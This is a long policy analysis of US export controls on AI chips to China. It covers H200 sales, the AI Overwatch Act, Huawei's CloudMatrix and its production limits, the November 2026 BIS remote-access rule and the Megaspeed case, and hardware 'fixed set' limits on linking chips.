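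Deliveries were much smaller. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In August Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. By November several large Chinese internet companies each had about that many. In nine months, 10,000 H200s can complete a training run the size of GPT-5's, but not one the size of Grok 4's.

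China's government was the main obstacle to H200 sales. Early in 2026 it was reportedly approving some imports on condition that the buyer also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese chips. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the combined total might be below 200,000. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips without giving up its aim of self-sufficiency.

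James adds that companies had to keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland. Hong Kong was convenient because US export rules treat it as part of China, but it is outside the mainland's customs border. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

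That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products in the quarter to October 25. At $34,000 each, the H100's price at release, that would be about 70,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost around $20 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the sales, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

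On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The licensing rule was still in force, so sales could resume if both Nvidia and Beijing wanted them to.

### The arguments over selling H200s

Trump defended the sales by saying they will support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The benefit to taxpayers has been modest so far. If the 25% tariff applied to the full price of the $2.4 billion of chips that Nvidia sold in its best-documented quarter, the government would have collected about $600 million.

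Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips have to rewrite and retest much of it before they can use Huawei's chips. If Chinese developers keep buying from Nvidia, they have less reason to do that work, and Huawei gets fewer customers and less practice.

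Tang and Tran doubt that this will work. They argue that H200s help Chinese companies train frontier models now, but that the sales do not seem to have changed Beijing's plan to replace American chips. They think China can rely on the imports until its own factories catch up.

Events since their February memo support them. China's government has left hundreds of thousands of approved chips in storage while its own companies are short of computing power, so it is evidently willing to sacrifice a lot for independence. But the same events weaken the warning about training, because China cannot train models on chips it does not let in.

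The possible gain for China is still large. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20, previously the best American chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. According to Tang and Tran, a million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If Beijing changed its mind, Chinese companies' supply of new high-end chips could roughly triple.

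Chatham House makes a different criticism, that Washington has been inconsistent. The administration relaxed controls on the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten controls through the Chip Security Act, a bill on verifying where exported chips are. Chatham House argues that this makes planning very uncertain for supply-chain partners such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. It also objects to treating chips as something to trade in negotiations, because it says their value as a bottleneck will not last.

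### The AI Overwatch Act

A bill in Congress would prevent the administration from extending these sales to newer chips. The AI Overwatch Act, whose leading Senate supporter is Republican Jim Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The Act's ban would change little at first, because BIS already refuses most applications for chips this powerful. It would be harder to undo, though, because a president would need Congress to change the law, while BIS can revise its own policy quickly, as it did for the H200. The ban would not cover the H200, so the 75,000-chip clusters would remain possible.

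Congress added the Act to the annual defence bill in July 2026. Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the White House to remove or weaken it (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the sponsors needed.

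Negotiators released the final text of the defence bill late on December 8. It contains the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9, followed by final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The sponsors chose the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

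### How Huawei links weaker chips

Huawei's best-documented large system is the CloudMatrix 384, which it began supplying in 2025. It contains 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips in 12 racks, with another four racks for the switches that connect them. Each chip does about 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a little under four-fifths of an H100's speed and less than a third of a GB300's. Huawei makes up the difference by using more than five times as many chips as Nvidia puts in a rack:

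| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit operations a second, per chip | 780 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
| 16-bit operations a second, whole system | 300 × 10^15 | 180 × 10^15 |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | about 300 | about 180 |
| Link speed per chip, both directions | 784 gigabytes a second | 1,800 gigabytes a second |
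| Power | about 560 kilowatts | about 140 kilowatts |

The whole system is therefore about two-thirds faster than Nvidia's rack, but it uses four times the power, or about 2.4 times as much electricity per operation. The CloudMatrix power figure is an April 2025 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Nvidia can connect the 72 chips in its rack with copper cables, which are cheap and reliable but carry very fast signals only a metre or two. Huawei's chips fill 16 racks, so most connections are too long for copper. Huawei links them with optical transceivers, small devices that turn electrical signals into laser light, send it along glass fibres and turn it back into electrical signals at the other end. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 transceivers in each system, or 18 for every chip. They increase the system's cost and power use and add parts that can fail.

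In return, all 384 chips can exchange data at nearly the same speed, even between racks. Huawei's engineers reported in 2025 that a chip lost less than 3% of its link speed when it communicated with a chip in another server instead of one in its own. Each chip can send about 390 gigabytes a second, whereas DeepSeek's H800s could send only about 50 to other servers.

A larger group of chips joined by fast links is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models. When Huawei's engineers ran DeepSeek's R1 on a CloudMatrix, they spread its experts over 320 dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Each 910C chip contains two dies. A single Nvidia rack would have had to place several experts on each chip. The test involved running a finished model, so it does not show how well thousands of 910Cs would train a new one.

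In September 2025 Huawei announced its next system, the much larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, for release in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei said it would do 8 × 10^18 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the equivalent of about 4,000 H100s. Each chip would be only about half as fast as an H100 on those numbers, but its links would carry 2,000 gigabytes a second, more than twice as much as the 910C's.

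The company also described a cluster of 64 such systems, with more than 520,000 chips and the computing power of about 265,000 H100s. The extrapolated training run of mid-2026 would require almost exactly that much computing power. These figures are the manufacturer's specifications, and keeping half a million linked chips working for months is much harder than designing the cluster.

A shortage of electricity is unlikely to prevent this. To match 270,000 H100s with 910Cs, Huawei would need about 342,000 chips in nearly 900 CloudMatrix systems, which would draw roughly 500 megawatts before cooling. Colossus 2 has almost twice that much power. A government that considered the cluster important enough could pay for the extra electricity, but it would first have to obtain the chips.

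### How many chips China can make

The estimate that Tang and Tran cite implies that Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. That upper limit depends on what counts as comparable. Press reports in September 2025 said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. If it did, those chips would have the combined computing power of about 473,000 H100s.

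Huawei may not have been able to get enough memory for so many chips. Each 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which are thin memory chips layered on top of each other and placed beside the processor. Without this memory, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of these stacks to China, including those made by Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Huawei had bought large numbers in advance, but that supply would eventually run out.

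CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, was still learning to make this kind of memory. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 910Cs, which together have the computing power of about 197,000 H100s. Huawei could make more 910Cs only by drawing on its stockpile, finding another supplier or using less memory per chip. Huawei has also announced its own memory for the Ascend 950 generation, which could ease the shortage if factories can produce enough of it.

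The processors are also difficult to make. Without TSMC, Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns in a single step, so it prints the finest layers in several steps on older machines. This takes longer, and each extra step can introduce defects. Every 910C needs two working dies, and Huawei also needs the same production lines for its phone chips.

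Some of Huawei's early Ascend chips used dies made outside China. Investigators found that TSMC had made large numbers of these dies for a company that passed them to Huawei, before TSMC stopped the deliveries in 2024. Huawei's 2025 chip sales therefore probably exceeded what China could make on its own at the time.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Under this forecast, Huawei's output would grow more slowly than Nvidia's.

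### What Chinese production means for export controls

China could probably build at least one very large cluster without American chips. The extrapolated training run would need 342,000 910Cs. That is more chips than CXMT's estimated memory output would allow in a year, but fewer than Huawei reportedly planned to make. Beijing would have to direct most of a year's supply to one site, leaving Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and the military to share the rest.

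American export controls therefore do more to limit how many large clusters China can have than to prevent it from having one. They force Chinese companies to choose between training new models and running existing ones for customers. That is a real constraint on a commercial industry in which several developers compete, but it matters less if the government decides to put one national project first.

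Refusing to sell a particular chip also achieves less as Chinese production grows. A million H200s would greatly increase China's supply if Huawei could make only a few hundred thousand chips, but would add much less if it could make several million. Refusing the sale would then mainly cost Nvidia revenue. American officials who want to sell older chips later therefore have a reason to watch Chinese memory and chip factories more closely than Nvidia's orders.

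Unlike a ban on Blackwell sales, restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines can slow Huawei directly, so the Match Act could affect Huawei's clusters more than the AI Overwatch Act. But the restrictions depend on Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies as well as American ones, and they give China another reason to develop replacements.

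## The November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies

Chinese companies that can't get enough American chips at home can rent them in other countries. Until November 2026 the United States mostly allowed this, because BIS did not regard renting out a computer as an export. A new rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to computing power equivalent to more than about 758 H100s. It also requires a licence for many shipments of such chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

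### Why renting was legal

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS said that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated software similarly, letting foreigners use a program on an American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

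BIS requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even for a site in another country, and it issued guidance on such companies in May 2026. Alibaba could not install Nvidia's best chips in its own building in Malaysia unless BIS granted a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one.

Nvidia saw such rentals as part of a strategy to keep the United States ahead in AI, while some security officials and politicians called them a loophole, according to the Thai news site Thairath Online. Nvidia's view has some merit, since rented chips stay outside China and Chinese developers keep writing software for them. But a Chinese developer who rents a cluster in Malaysia for three months can take the finished model back to China as a file.

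In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend the law that authorizes the EAR to remote access (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The administration acted ten months later by changing the regulations.

### The Megaspeed case

The rule appeared during a scandal over Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. Its founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, controlled a British Virgin Islands company that bought the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. Thairath Online, citing customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, reports that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. More than half were from the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia may not sell to China.

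The New York Times investigation *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* made the case widely known in October 2025. It describes Alice Huang standing beside Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive and no relation, at a reception for major customers in Taipei in June 2024. Over the following year, Megaspeed bought $2 billion of Nvidia technology. At one site in Malaysia, American visitors found the company's Nvidia products still in their boxes. This was suspicious because a company that rents out computing power earns nothing from boxed chips, but the building may not have been ready.

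Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises the newspaper's allegation that Megaspeed either made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Sending them to China without a licence would have been illegal, but renting them to a Chinese company in Malaysia generally was not.

Megaspeed needed a licence to receive the chips if its ultimate parent was Chinese, even if all of them stayed in Malaysia. C4ADS (2026) describes a web of owners who may have ties to China, which is a reason to investigate but not proof of a Chinese parent. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has such ties. Megaspeed denies helping anyone get around the controls and says it takes its obligations under US law extremely seriously.

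A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirms the main steps of the US government's Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. By November 11, 2026, there were no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

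Later that month BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, so supplying them with goods covered by the EAR requires a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

One of the seven, Apex, belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Another, Speedmatrix, is Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. It reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore (Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). The new rule covers this kind of arrangement, whether or not Megaspeed smuggled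 chips.

### Who needs a licence

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Because of a presidential order on terminology, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", so "advanced SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI chips such as the H100.

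The rule leaves much of the 2009 opinion in place. Instead of declaring that a rental is an export, it restricts the chips that make the rental possible. The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export or re-export an advanced chip, or to transfer one within a foreign country, if two conditions hold:

- The chip will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
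- The person supplying the chip has "knowledge" of this, which in the EAR includes being aware of a high probability.

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells servers with 2,000 H100s to an operator in Johor. If the manufacturer knows that the operator has promised half of them to Tencent, it needs a licence. If the operator signs the contract with Tencent a year later, the manufacturer has not broken the rule, but the operator now needs a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule treats this change of use as a new transfer, even if the operator had no part in the original export.

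The rule covers indirect access, so the operator can't avoid it by renting the chips to a Singaporean reseller that rents them to Tencent. The operator also can't rely on the usual *de minimis* exception, which exempts many foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts, so a server made in Malaysia with restricted American chips is still covered.

The wording seems to leave out clusters in the United States. A chip that stays in the country is not exported, and "transfer (in-country)" in the EAR means a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia would therefore probably be outside section 744.24, though American authorities could monitor a data center operator there much more easily than one in Johor.

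### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The threshold equals about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 TPP each) or about 300 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, at about 40,000 TPP each. A Chinese customer could use four full racks of GB300s (288 chips) and stay just below the threshold, but a fifth rack would exceed it.

TPP measures speed, not total computation. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, although the second does about 36 times as much computation.

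An operator with several Chinese customers also has to decide whether to add up the computing power it provides to them. The rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. Ten customers with 200 H100s each would individually be below the threshold but together far above it. Adding them up is the safer reading, since Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an "aggregate" and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

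### Linked data centres

The rule also counts "linked data centres" together, to stop operators from avoiding the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

For example, an operator might rent one Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three sites, in Johor, Singapore and Jakarta. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the operator needs a licence.

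This definition is very broad. Large cloud companies routinely move work between sites and keep copies of customers' data at more than one, so they may have to treat sites in several countries as one data centre and add up the Chinese use of all of them. The definition doesn't require connections fast enough to train a model across the sites, so the rule covers many networks that would be of little use as a training cluster.

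The definition still has a gap, because it depends on links between facilities. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,000. Each operator would be below the threshold, and their sites would not be linked in the ordinary sense. The chips would be poorly suited to a single large training run, but they could run more than 2,300 copies of a 100-billion-parameter model. The sites might become "linked" if the customer's software shared work among them, but the operators would have trouble noticing.

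### Recommender systems and existing customers

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which videos, posts or products to show each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives those used by online retailers and social media companies as examples, and says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could greatly benefit ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

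The exemption makes sense, since TikTok's video rankings are of little military use, but it makes the operator's job harder because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The operator may not be able to tell the difference from how much electricity the chips use. To rely on the exemption safely, the operator would need some way to check what the customer's software is doing, which many customers would not want.

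Operators that were already providing Chinese companies with more computing power than the threshold have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". Applying by the deadline is not enough, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss it if BIS is slow. Chips already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period under certain conditions.

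BIS will review applications case by case. It could approve very few rentals or most of them, just as it approved hundreds of thousands of advanced chips for China itself.

The rule could also affect past rentals. According to Morrison Foerster, it makes significant but "contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies were already using remotely. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion would have a good argument against being punished for those rentals, at least if no other export rule applied.

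### Licences for five more countries

A second part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will divert chips. Advanced chips going to those countries now need a licence even if no Chinese company will use them, so a Malaysian hospital could need a licence to buy a single H100.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement, provided the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But Microsoft still needs a licence to rent Alibaba more than 12 million TPP of computing power at that site, because section 744.24 applies separately.

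The American exemption protects projects that the US government has little reason to distrust. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local ones, and that advantage may serve no security purpose if those local companies have no Chinese customers.

The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls. A provider that moves its Chinese rental business to Vietnam or the Philippines would still need a licence under section 744.24, and the move might prompt the secretary to extend the second requirement to that country.

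The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and made it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have foreign factories make advanced chips without a licence.

### Malaysia, Singapore and China respond

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of approved investment, or 35.2% of the total (Mustaffa, 2026, in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

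Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply but asked Washington to explain how licensing would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties. He planned to pass the official requirements on to all 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Johari also said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, though his government was investigating Megaspeed's local unit.

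After the Entity List decision, Malaysia said it would advise operators not to house, rent space to or otherwise serve any of the seven companies. It also pointed out that PT Megaspeed International, which BIS had listed under Malaysia, is not a Malaysian company. Tan describes it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

A few days before the rule, Johari said that Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Such a law could help BIS more than the advisory notices, because Malaysian officials, unlike American officials, can demand records and enter buildings there.

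Singapore has cooperated more directly. Its police took part in the June 2025 inspection of Megaspeed, and its authorities have their own investigation.

China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States imposed the controls unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Lenders reacted before any of these governments knew the details. On November 13, Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, quoted bankers who said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had halted. BIS announced the rule two days later, so the cause must have been the Megaspeed affair and the expectation of new controls.

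Mustaffa's sources expected projects that depend on Chinese customers to struggle for money. One former project manager in Shanghai thought that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. But he also said that operators had been reserving much more electricity than they needed, about half of it for Chinese clients they hoped to find, so some of that capacity might not have been built even without the rule.

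### Whether the threshold is too low

The threshold looks very low beside the clusters that train frontier models:

| Use or rule | H100s or similar chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese military laboratory's request, May 2025 | 16 |
| **Threshold for renting to Chinese companies** | **about 758** |
| Supercomputer under the US definition, by 64-bit speed | 1,493 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 |
| Run the size of GPT-5's within nine months | 7,000 |
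| Run of the size extrapolated for mid-2026 within nine months | 270,000 |

With 758 H100s, a company would need almost seven years to complete a training run the size of GPT-5's. If the only aim were to stop frontier training, BIS could have set the threshold several times higher without much risk.

A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large amount of computing power from many small rentals, and it limits smaller training runs. Training DeepSeek's V3 on 758 chips of the kind DeepSeek used would have taken about five months. Many of the experiments behind a frontier model also need only hundreds of chips. For running finished models, 758 H100s can hold about 250 copies of a model with 100 billion parameters, which is useful but not remarkable.

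The rule burdens ordinary businesses. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek used in its own estimate, 758 chips cost about $13 million a year. A Chinese carmaker or bank could easily spend that on AI abroad, and its computing provider would then need a licence unless the work was for a recommender system. Because the threshold is fixed, more companies will reach it as computing gets cheaper.

No plausible threshold would have stopped the small military purchases found in Chinese procurement records, because a laboratory that wants 16 chips can rent them and stay far below any such limit. Other export rules may forbid these rentals, but section 744.24 does not help detect them. The threshold is therefore reasonable for slowing Chinese AI companies but too high to keep the Chinese military from renting chips at all.

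### Whether operators can know their customers

The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to check their customers thoroughly, including for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This is easy when the customer is large and open. Alibaba is well known to be based in China, and a contract for hundreds of chips usually involves negotiations, bank references and site visits by engineers.

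Identifying a customer's owners is much harder when the customer wants to hide them. Megaspeed was a Singaporean company whose shares had passed through the British Virgin Islands, and its owners remain unclear after more than two years of official investigation. An operator's compliance department can't be expected to do better than the Commerce Department. Customers can also change owners after they sign, or rent part of their capacity to someone else.

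Under the "knowledge" test, operators don't break section 744.24 merely by being deceived, but they risk breaking it if they ignore obvious warning signs. One such sign is a new company with no other business that wants 2,000 chips, especially if all its engineers log in from China.

Nervous operators may refuse customers with any Chinese connection, even customers the rule does not cover. A Singaporean start-up with a Chinese minority investor could lose its cloud provider even though its headquarters and parent are in Singapore.

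### Whether BIS can enforce it

A customs officer might find a smuggled chip at a border, but renting computing power leaves only contracts, payments and network traffic as evidence. BIS inspectors who visit a data centre in Johor can count the chips, but they need the operator's records to learn who is using them.

The small scale also makes their job harder. Four racks of GB300s use a little under 0.6 megawatts, while Malaysia's approved data centres could eventually draw about 23,500 megawatts. Even the 10-megawatt sites that BIS singled out in its May 2025 guidance are much larger than four racks.

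The Megaspeed case suggests that BIS can act, but slowly. BIS began investigating the company in 2024 and blacklisted it in November 2026, after it had imported billions of dollars' worth of chips. The joint statement also cites 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations. Those cases show that the government can prosecute people who move chips, but they don't show whether it can detect a hidden rental.

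BIS has more influence over the supply of new chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of receiving the request for records, without waiting for a court. An operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips therefore has a strong reason to obey. The bankers' reaction suggests that an operator without a clear way to comply may also be unable to get a loan. The threat of losing supply is weakest against a company that already has all the chips it needs and plans to rent them out until they wear out.

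Enforcement will therefore probably work best against large, permanent clusters for well-known Chinese companies, which are also the clusters that matter most for training. Short rentals through shell companies will be much harder to stop.

### Whether Chinese companies will turn to Chinese chips

If Chinese companies lose their foreign clusters, they will need computing power from elsewhere, and Huawei wants to supply it. Nvidia made the same argument against the AI Diffusion Rule. The argument is stronger here because these customers are Chinese and already under pressure from Beijing to buy domestic chips.

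Huawei could not replace the lost capacity quickly. If half of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were about two and a half times as fast as an H100 and the rest were about as fast as one, together they would equal around 240,000 H100s. Based on the estimate of Chinese memory production discussed earlier, Huawei could make the equivalent of only about 197,000 H100s in all of 2026. There is no public evidence that Chinese companies were using all of Megaspeed's chips, but the comparison shows how much one foreign supplier could add to the Chinese total.

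If companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance lose access to Malaysian clusters, their quickest substitute may be the American H200s that were reportedly still waiting in Hong Kong in November. They will also have a stronger case for asking Beijing to release those chips. The new rule could then move Chinese training from Johor to the mainland, where American officials are even less able to observe it. If Beijing refuses, the rule will have delayed Chinese developers, who will have to wait for Huawei's chips.

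Operators in Southeast Asia could also install Huawei's chips for Chinese customers. This is risky for most of them because BIS has warned about using such chips without a US licence. A data centre that depends on Microsoft or Nvidia is unlikely to do it. Megaspeed would risk much less because it can no longer buy American chips.

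## Hardware that limits how many chips can be linked

Export rules depend heavily on buyers' statements about their chips, and BIS has few ways to check those statements. Since 2023, BIS and outside researchers have been considering chips that cannot join a large cluster. The main proposal is the fixed set, a group of chips that exchange data at full speed with each other but only very slowly with anything else.

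A buyer could use a fixed set of chips to run AI models or train small ones, but not to train a frontier model. The main alternative is offline licensing, in which each chip slows or stops unless its owner keeps renewing a digital licence. Chip makers already sell some of the security features that both ideas need, but as of April 2026 the fixed set was still a proposal.

### How a fixed set works

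The idea appeared in the chip rule of October 2023. BIS asked companies for technical ways to keep restricted chips from training large models, and said it could then exempt those chips from the licence requirement. Its example was a product with up to 256 accelerators whose data transfer with the outside was limited to 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, developed the idea and introduced the term "fixed set".

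Kulp also contributed to a later account by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Combined with BIS's example, it gives roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in a protected part of each chip, along with a list of the other chips in its set.
2. When two chips connect, each uses its key to produce a digital signature, a code that the other chip can check but cannot forge.
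3. If each chip is on the other's list, they exchange data at full speed. If not, they slow the connection or refuse it.
4. The chips keep testing for changes, such as extra chips or altered firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs a chip), and disable themselves if they detect any.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, suggests a simpler version, in which chips could just count the devices on their fast network and slow down if there were too many. Its *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls the whole approach "bandwidth bottlenecking".

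Engineers could also enforce the limit through encryption. The chips would encrypt everything they send, and only chips in the same set would have the keys to read it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the H100 already has circuits to encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor. Nvidia would probably have to add similar circuits for NVLink.

### What a set of 256 chips could do

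Suppose a company buys one set of 256 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier for H100s, it could do the following:

| Task | Result with 256 H100s |
|---|---|
| Run a finished model with 100 billion parameters | 85 copies at once |
| Train an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens | 5 days |
| Train a model like DeepSeek's V3 (3.7 × 10^24 FLOP) | 14 months |
| Train a model like GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP) | 20 years |
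| Train a model like Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 155 years |

A hospital, bank or university could do most of its AI work on such a set, including adapting a large model that someone else had trained. A company that wanted to train a frontier model would have to combine many sets, and the slow outside connection is meant to prevent that.

For example, a run the size of GPT-5's needs about 7,000 H100s, or 28 sets, to finish within nine months. Suppose each set holds a full copy of a 100-billion-parameter model, and the sets pool their gradients after every four million tokens. The chips would finish the calculations for each update in less than a second. Each set would then have to send 200 gigabytes of gradients, which takes at least 200 seconds at the limit of 1 gigabyte a second, so the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time. Without the limit, the network cards of a set's 256 chips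 could together send the same data in about a sixtieth of a second.

Text takes up far less space than gradients. At about four bytes per token, a limit of 1 gigabyte a second would allow 250 million tokens a second, so it would hardly affect people sending questions to a finished model. Loading a new model would be slower, taking more than three minutes for a 100-billion-parameter model and about 11 for DeepSeek's V3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a physical switch that would occasionally allow a fast connection, such as once every 48 hours, so operators could load models quickly.

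A fixed set therefore does little to limit how many copies of a model someone can run, since a buyer can run separate copies on each set. Much smaller sets would restrict running models as well as training them. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little to hold V3 even at one byte per parameter. But eight H200s have enough, so regulators would have to lower the permitted number of chips as chips improved. They would also have to lower it to keep limiting training, since 256 GB300s are as powerful as about 640 H100s.

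### How it differs from earlier limits

The link-speed rule of October 2022 treated all of a chip's fast connections alike, so Nvidia could meet it by slowing the links inside each server. A fixed set leaves those links at full speed and restricts the connections a buyer would need to build a larger cluster. Its limit is also much lower. Each H800 could exchange 400 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, while BIS's example would allow an entire set of 256 chips to exchange 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside the set.

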